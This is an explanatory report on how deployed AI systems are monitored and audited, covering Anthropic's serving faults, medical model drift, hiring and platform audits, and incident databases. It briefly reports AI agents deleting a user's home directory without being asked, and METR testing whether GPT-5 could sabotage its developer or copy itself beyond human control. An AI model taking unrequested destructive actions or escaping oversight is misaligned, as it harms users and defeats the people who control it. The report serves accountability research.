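| Fault | Began | Effect | First fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
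| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | 5 August | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of words | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| A software change triggered a hidden compiler bug | 25 August | The model sometimes failed to consider the likeliest next word | 4 September |

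The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, but the company did not immediately connect them with what looked like a routine change.

Anthropic had checked its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and releases to small groups of users. It concluded that these evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A small fault would also be hard to see in a test score. On a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model normally answers 80% correctly. If the fault sends 0.8% of questions to the wrong server and spoils a quarter of those answers, the score falls by about 0.2 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves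 it by about 1.3. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed inconsistent.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, which works best for faults that people can see, such as Thai characters in an English sentence. Users may not notice a plausible but wrong answer about a medicine.

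### Drift in medical AI

Hospitals have to watch for drift in models that predict illness. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. The patients may change, for instance when a hospital starts to serve an older district. An illness may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the same signs may come to mean something else, perhaps because doctors have adopted a new treatment.

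*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in April 2020. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients in the hospital, and the model was raising false alarms. Staff could detect this failure because the alarms were a nuisance, but they would not have been disturbed by a model that raised too few.

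Hospitals can look for such changes with a control chart, a method that Dolin and colleagues say researchers have used to track the inputs of medical AI. One kind adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is today's measurement, μ is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of patients, the allowance is 1 percentage point and the hospital investigates when S exceeds 8. If the share rises to 13% and stays there, S grows by 2 points a day and crosses the limit on the fifth day. The hospital could also catch the quiet model by running a second chart for decreases. The charts detect changes in the share of patients flagged, but someone still has to find out whether patients are worse off.

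Many hospitals do nothing so systematic. Dolin and colleagues describe current checks as manual and sporadic, and warn that significant harm may occur before clinicians notice a decline. They put the share of tools with a surveillance plan at 9%. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) found the same percentage for a narrower measure. It examined the US Food and Drug Administration's public summaries of 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023, and 9.0% of the summaries (about 62) included a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

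The true share of devices with some kind of monitoring plan could be higher than 9%, because a manufacturer may have a plan that the summary leaves out. A manufacturer may also have a plan and not carry it out. The figure is therefore good evidence that the public record rarely shows how anyone will monitor these devices, but weaker evidence of how many go unmonitored.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, divide the monitoring of newer health products built on chatbots between developers, who track drift and stability, and the organisations that adopt the products, which watch for effects on safety. They doubt that complaints and serious incidents alone will reveal problems. Ideally, they write, monitoring would also cover patients' health outcomes, but separate organisations often hold those records. For a slow disease such as cancer, even a hospital that holds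 both the predictions and the later diagnoses may have to wait years to learn whether the predictions were correct.

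## What outside audits have found and missed

A hospital that uses a prediction model often has information that the company selling it lacks, such as which patients later fell ill. Researchers with access to hospital records have found serious faults in products that had passed their makers' own checks. Other auditors have examined little more than paperwork. Much of what an audit finds depends on who pays the auditors and who decides what they examine.

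### Who pays and who sets the scope

Companies can audit their own products. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a way of doing this before launch. Most of them worked at Google. Their framework has five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for, review the ethics of that use and assess its likely social impact.
2. Mapping. They find out who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of ways the product could fail.
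3. Artifact collection. They gather the records of how the team built the product, including descriptions of the training data, and note any gaps.
4. Testing. They try to provoke the failures that seem most serious.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's stated principles and recommend changes, or recommend dropping the product.

The paper applies this to an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The mapping stage identifies a risk for people who smile differently, for instance because they are autistic, and artifact collection shows that only about 22% of the people in the training photos were over 45. An outsider would have needed many test customers to discover either problem. But internal auditors report mainly to colleagues, who can ignore them without anyone else knowing.

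A company can also commission an outside audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warn that a client who controls publication can distort the result. They cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a hiring software company, which led to conflicting accounts of the audit's findings. Academics, journalists and campaigners often examine systems uninvited. Some experts would not call this work auditing, because an audit in the strict sense checks a product against an agreed standard.

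| Kind of audit | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Usual access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | The company | The company | Code, data, documents and staff |
| Commissioned | The company | The company, by contract | Whatever the contract allows |
| Required by law | Usually the company | The law, with many details left to the company and the auditor | Depends on the law |
| Uninvited | A university, newspaper, charity or public funder | The auditor | The product's outputs, or records from an organisation that uses it |

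The best evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the change in payment.

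### The health score

Obermeyer and colleagues, who found the bias in the hospital risk score, used records from a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, they had the risk score, later spending, diagnoses and measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol.

The hospital automatically considered patients for extra care if their score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The developer's checks against cost had shown nothing wrong because patients with the same score later cost about the same, regardless of race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients.

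The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The second figure is well below the 46.5% that the study gives for closing the gap, because the 46.5% comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model can only predict. The simulation repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it until no such swap remained.

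The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result: Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This trial used stored data, so it didn't measure how many patients have since received care that they would otherwise have missed. New York's regulators also asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the score, to show that the score did not discriminate or else stop using it.

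### The sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, also supplies a model that warns of sepsis. The company reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, whose hospital later switched the model off during the pandemic. They measured an accuracy of 0.63. With an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

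| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had also recognised most of the cases it caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

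Timing explains much of the gap between the two sets of figures. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the accuracy rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then the patient's record may show that a doctor has ordered tests or antibiotics, and a model that uses such orders can pick up what the doctor already suspects. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly and found that the model's accuracy was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but only 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

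Epic objected that the 2021 study did not allow for the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. That is a reasonable point about one hospital's results, but it also means that other hospitals could learn little from Epic's published figures about how well the model would work for them. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

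Both audit teams used a deployer's records to compare the output with patients' actual health, and both chose a comparison the developer had not made. Few outsiders can audit a social media feed or a hiring tool this way, because the company that runs it usually holds the only useful records. Lawmakers have tried to solve this by requiring companies to hire auditors.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool must tell applicants so and publish a summary of each year's independent bias audit. The law sets no minimum for the impact ratios in the audit. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the software and what evidence to collect.

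For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example by outweighing every other factor. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said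 that the law did not apply to them.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators start to suspect discrimination. But in interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that clients may withhold bad results because these could help rejected applicants sue, which could cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, but the researchers could not establish why.

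For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% of these audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. In the earlier reports, 9 of 386 ratios were that low, with about 30 ratios per report. If low ratios occurred at random at that rate, about half of such reports would include one, so the 53% figure does not necessarily mean that low ratios had become more common.

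Data quality is a bigger concern. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and one auditor had a computer generate random scores for invented people, so that audit provided no information about the tool. Auditors who used real records could pool data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

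In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, which makes the impact ratios uncertain. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9, but another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all 400 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 450 / 1,400, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 400 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.21. Using bounds of this kind, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that their assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, they found that 28% could be.

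The law's measure can also miss bias in tools that score applicants. Auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 5%. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores, and the second group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of the first group and 46% of the second would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviewed only the top 5%, the ratio would be about 0.66, but the employer could still publish the 0.85 figure.

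City officials did not make up for these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to enforce the law, so it had little chance of learning about violations.

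The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department contacts them. More enforcement could increase the number of published audits, but it would not change what the law requires auditors to measure.

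### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much broader task. Very large online platforms and search engines have to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, for instance to public health or elections. Every year they must pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the Act. Auditors are entitled to all relevant data, including data about algorithms.

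Nineteen providers published their first audits in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. On the duty to assess and reduce risks, most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom judged whether the platform had identified the right risks or whether the countermeasures worked.

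Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes the limits of EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected documents and code to confirm that the main factors in YouTube's recommendations matched the public description. But it declined to give any opinion on how YouTube designed, ran and monitored its algorithms. It explained that algorithms can contain bias and may not work as intended, which are good reasons to examine them. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

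Auditors also declined to judge compliance with many obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing risks, arguing that the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act. The audit therefore reached no conclusion on the subjects where the Commission had most reason to suspect a problem. Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

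Where auditors did give an opinion, they often judged platforms by the platforms' own definitions. The Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely manner. Facebook defined this as within 72 hours, and EY had agreed by contract not to interpret the law. Platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after a user chose it, but EY's report did not mention the problem, which an auditor could have found in a few minutes with a phone.

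Auditors also interpret the same rule differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms let influencers disclose paid content. The auditors judged all eight compliant, although they differed in how they understood the obligation and how carefully they checked.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, was stricter. It gave opinions even on matters the Commission was investigating, and concluded that X had failed to assess some risks properly, including how its recommender affected them. X refused to follow the recommendations on these points, saying that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Other auditors may have learned that they can lose a client by criticizing it, although X was within its rights to change auditors and doing so can protect auditors' independence.

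The second year's audits, published in late 2025, reported better results. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, counted positive opinions on 79% of obligations, up from 72%, and negative opinions on 6%, down from 11%. The rest were positive with comments. These three categories add up to 100% in both years, so the count appears to leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. A platform could therefore raise its share of positive opinions by complying better or by hiring an auditor who gives no opinion on the difficult obligations.

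Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in the first year auditors gave every platform except Wikipedia at least one negative conclusion. But only X received one on assessing and reducing risks, the part of the Act most likely to reveal harm to users.

### Audits of leading AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models let some outsiders test the models before release, usually on terms the companies set. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) describes fairly generous terms for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 about four weeks before release, let it read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and provided information about how the model had been trained. METR had few ways to verify that information. OpenAI's communications and legal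 staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe, such as by sabotaging its developer or copying itself beyond human control. It did not assess how six months of use would affect a lonely teenager, which evaluators can't observe by testing a model before release.

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also form an internal safety team by that date and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary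 and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The companies will pay their own auditors, as the platforms do in Europe. "Safety" could cover almost anything. The White House mentioned one specific aim for the companies' internal controls, which is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check for that thoroughly without examining whether a chatbot encourages delusions. The agreement might still help if the auditors can read internal test results and complaints, and can publish their findings without the company's approval.

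### Do weak audits do more harm than good?

Critics of these arrangements call audits that mainly improve a company's image "audit washing". They fear that a weak audit is worse than none because it leads customers and regulators to stop looking. Some companies do use audits this way. One vendor of hiring software wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not show how many applicants were in each group. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even a sound accuracy test would not have addressed the main complaint against Clearview, which was about how it had obtained people's photographs.

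How much reassurance a clean audit should provide depends on how often the auditor would notice a fault. Suppose that 30% of hiring tools have a serious fault and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they detect half of the faults, the chance that a tool with a clean audit is faulty falls from 30% to

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 18%.

If reviewers detect 1 fault in 17, roughly the New York department's rate by the Comptroller's count, the chance falls to 29%. A clean result from such a reviewer is almost worthless, and an employer who stops checking because of it will be worse off than before.

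Audits have also led companies to fix faults, most clearly in facial analysis software. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for that group.

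That comparison suggests that public criticism prompted the improvement, although five companies are a small sample. The three named companies also knew what the test was like and may have improved more on it than in ordinary use. Government testers changed their methods too. According to Raji, Xu and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so its tests gave false assurance. Gender Shades, an uninvited audit, exposed this problem. The institute then measured those differences and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than White men.

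Raji, Xu and colleagues also credit outside investigators with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the redesign of several systems. This record probably makes audits look more effective than they are, since investigations that changed nothing attract less attention. It also comes largely from people who chose their own questions and published their answers. The yearly audits in New York and Europe have produced far fewer publicly known results so far. A few companies did respond, including an employer that told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply, though nobody knows whether its applicants there get fairer treatment from human recruiters.

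Abolishing the weak audits would still mean losing useful information. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much data was missing only because the law had made employers publish their figures, and the European reports revealed how platforms define their own duties. Facebook, for example, counts violations as frequent only after a user has broken the rules seven times in a year, and the penalty then starts with a 24-hour block. Outsiders can criticise a rule like that once they know it exists. Audits create false assurance mainly when they are presented as proof that a system is safe. A regulator could reduce this by making auditors state, next to each favourable opinion, which harms they did not test for.

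## What public incident records show

Anyone can search public incident databases, which cover thousands of systems, whereas an audit usually examines one system at one time. The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs or whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because most cases reach them through the news.

### How cases get into the databases

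*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026. Contributors submit articles, and human editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors made 84% of the 5,866 submissions up to early 2026, and most just sent in stories they came across. The database's contents therefore depend partly on what these contributors read.

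In September 2026, four of the five latest incidents on the home page of the AI Incident Database came from arrests or prosecutions. In the fifth, a doctor's AI note-taker falsely recorded that an Australian patient took illegal drugs. One of the arrests dated from 2022, so the incident totals for past years are still growing.

The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is largely automated. A news platform supplies articles grouped by event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. Earlier in 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) later put the total at over 17,000, presumably counting both incidents and hazards. The software processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the others may create a second entry for the same event. The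 monitor also includes some general stories about trends.

In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged these two collections with the AIAAIC Repository in September 2026. They removed duplicates and reports in which AI had not yet harmed anyone, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify each one by cause, type of risk, severity and level of risk under the EU's AI Act. It labels 51% of incidents as intentional, and deepfake video is the most common purpose of the systems involved. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the share of incidents due to unreliable or incapable systems fell between 2021 and 2025. But the share due to fraud and scams rose over the same years, so the first share could have fallen even if the number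 of unreliable systems stayed the same.

None of these projects can require a company to hand over its records, so they have to rely on published material, usually news reports.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported.

Suppose a database records 10 cases of some harm one year and 60 the next. The table uses invented numbers to show two of the many possible explanations.

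| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Second year, safer product | 3 billion | 0.5 | 1,500 | 4% | 60 |
| Second year, more dangerous product | 1 billion | 6 | 6,000 | 1% | 60 |

The incident database would look the same whether each use of a system had become half as dangerous or six times as dangerous.

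Incident counts also depend on how a database defines an entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

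### Separating exposure from harm

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, separately from harm itself. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure for two periods, using an authoritative source if there is one, and otherwise combined partial sources or expert judgement. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded.

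The two trends then determine a label:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish both trends, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable.

Their main example is the question about chatbots and self-harm. They estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week and assumed that 0.15% of them discuss suicide, the figure OpenAI published for ChatGPT. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's evaluations to estimate how often the chatbot responds badly: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. The result was 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They labelled the trend "mitigating" because the share of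 these conversations that were harmful fell by almost half, although the total number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds.

This result depends on OpenAI's own evaluations, because the calculation uses their rate of bad responses as the harm per conversation for every chatbot Americans use. If companion apps popular with teenagers improved less than ChatGPT, the true decline was smaller. The evaluations also used challenging conversations, so the totals may be too high. Allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a probability of 59% and "escalating" 10%.

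The evidence on driverless cars is better. US companies have to report certain crashes, and those reports show 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, because the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, partly from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, but the rate still fell unless that figure is more than 70% too high.

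Three other questions were unclassifiable: AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests due to facial recognition, and investment scams that use deepfakes. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two such arrests a year from 2022 to 2024, but nobody keeps a full count of facial recognition searches by state and local police. The scams are hard to count because attackers don't announce their failures and victims seldom complain. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation.

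Comparing two periods also removes reporting bias only if the bias stays the same. If newspapers gain or lose interest in a harm, the trend in recorded cases will be wrong even when the analyst knows the exposure exactly.

### What news reports reveal about oversight

Incident records can also suggest whether the rules for monitoring deployed systems have any visible effect. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database to 480 by keeping incidents from 2020 onwards and excluding scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and similar cases. They compared these 480 with provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Software searched each record for signs of compliance, such as words about monitoring, notification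 or recall.

Few of the obligations left any trace:

- In 77.1% of incidents there was no evidence of the monitoring after release that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.
- Among incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report.
- The data protection law applied to 219 incidents, and in 92.2% of them the record was too thin for a verdict.
- In 57.5% of incidents somebody recalled, suspended or withdrew the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

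The last figure is probably the most reliable, because journalists are likely to mention a product's withdrawal. They have much less reason to mention routine monitoring, and the Act's incident reports go to authorities, not to the public. A company could therefore have met both duties and still count among the failures. The EU adopted the Act only in 2024, so many of these incidents happened before its duties existed. The study can't show how many companies broke the law, because it measures only the oversight that the public can see.

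Mumtaz and colleagues also found that outsiders had detected 95% of the incidents. When a company finds a fault and quietly fixes it, no newspaper reports it and it never enters the database, so it doesn't follow that companies miss 95% of harms.

They put most weight on the 24 incidents that companies had detected internally. Of these, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But their measure of compliance includes how the incident came to light, so internal detection already counts as evidence of monitoring, and part of the gap follows from that definition. They don't acknowledge this problem, though they do acknowledge others, including the small number of cases and the likelihood that companies with good monitoring are better run in general.

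### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla used company filings to see how many publicly known incidents the companies acknowledge. They linked 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies and searched the annual, quarterly and current reports each company filed in the 12 months after an incident. For each incident, they recorded the most specific statement they could find.

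| Most specific statement in the filings | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Mentioned only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Discussed that kind of technology or harm in general | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the general statements were only loosely relevant. Just 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the harm.

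Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had cost them money or brought them legal trouble. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its driverless car subsidiary. The sample also contained 70 incidents of misinformation or other harmful content and 57 of generative AI errors. Companies did not identify any of these incidents, or any legal consequences of them, in their filings.

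The exact count is slightly uncertain because a second coder disagreed about all three incidents in the legal category, and a later review moved one of them to the first category. To check their searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed disclosures. By the rule of three, the searches could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of the other incidents. That would add roughly 20 disclosures and leave about 90% of incidents unidentified.

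The companies may have done nothing wrong by leaving incidents out of their filings, since a chatbot's false answer may matter a great deal to one person but very little to Alphabet's shareholders. All 307 incidents were already public, so an omission isn't evidence that the company failed to notice the incident. But the omissions mean that nobody can use the filings to fill the gaps in the databases.

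Allmendinger and colleagues applied a more lenient test to a larger sample of 1,901 incidents. They checked whether a company's filings had mentioned the *type* of risk, either before the incident or in the next report. The filings had done so for half of the incidents. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, and rewrote an existing warning to refer to the incident in another 23 cases.

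### Searching social media for harms

People often describe bad experiences online long before a journalist writes about them. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried to use these accounts as an early warning. They collected 5.7 million posts made in 1,000 Reddit discussion groups from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, or serious worry about it. It then summarised each of these posts and sorted the problems into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list.

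The method found harms that experts' lists describe only broadly or leave out. Some users said that AI agents had taken drastic actions nobody had asked for, such as deleting a user's entire home directory while the user was away. About 8,500 posts expressed grief after a company changed or withdrew a chatbot the user had grown attached to. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The reaction was visible within days. A news database would probably have recorded at most a few stories about upset users.

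To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 70% were about harm from AI, which suggests that around 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept in total were not. The paper also reports that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, but this holds only for the test sample. The figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. In the full collection the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept, so the same error rate could mean that it missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80% of them. A single post is a very weak basis for that estimate, but it shows how much a test with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts can overstate the share of relevant posts a filter finds when most of the material is irrelevant.

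The posts also have limits. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population. They can't report harms they don't connect with an algorithm, such as harms from the hospital risk score. Nobody checked whether the events happened, and 45% of the posts expressed ordinary frustration with a product, sometimes alongside a more serious complaint. Rowe and colleagues therefore treat the posts as leads for further research, not as a count of incidents.

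### Why diffuse harms hardly ever become incidents

The MIT tracker has a category for socioeconomic and environmental harms, which includes effects on jobs and the concentration of power. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, this category contains no more than three incidents in any year. The tracker includes far more deepfakes and scams, which each have an identifiable victim and often a police report. The low count for socioeconomic harms is therefore not good evidence that AI has hardly affected anyone's job.

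Incident databases record events, and a diffuse harm may not include one. If a feed makes insomnia slightly more common, no single case would interest a newspaper, and an editor could not say when the incident happened. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, by contrast, there is a date, a place, a victim and usually a police report.

Harm to the public at large is also less likely to lead to lawsuits, another common source of incident records. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that such harm rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. Their results fit this explanation. Companies' filings mentioned the type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of those that damaged the supply of information, democracy or the distribution of power.

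Diffuse harms sometimes get into the records, usually because an organisation has measured them. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The outlets could count their visitors and had a strong reason to complain. Readers who saw less independent news as a result would have found the change much harder to notice, and therefore to report.

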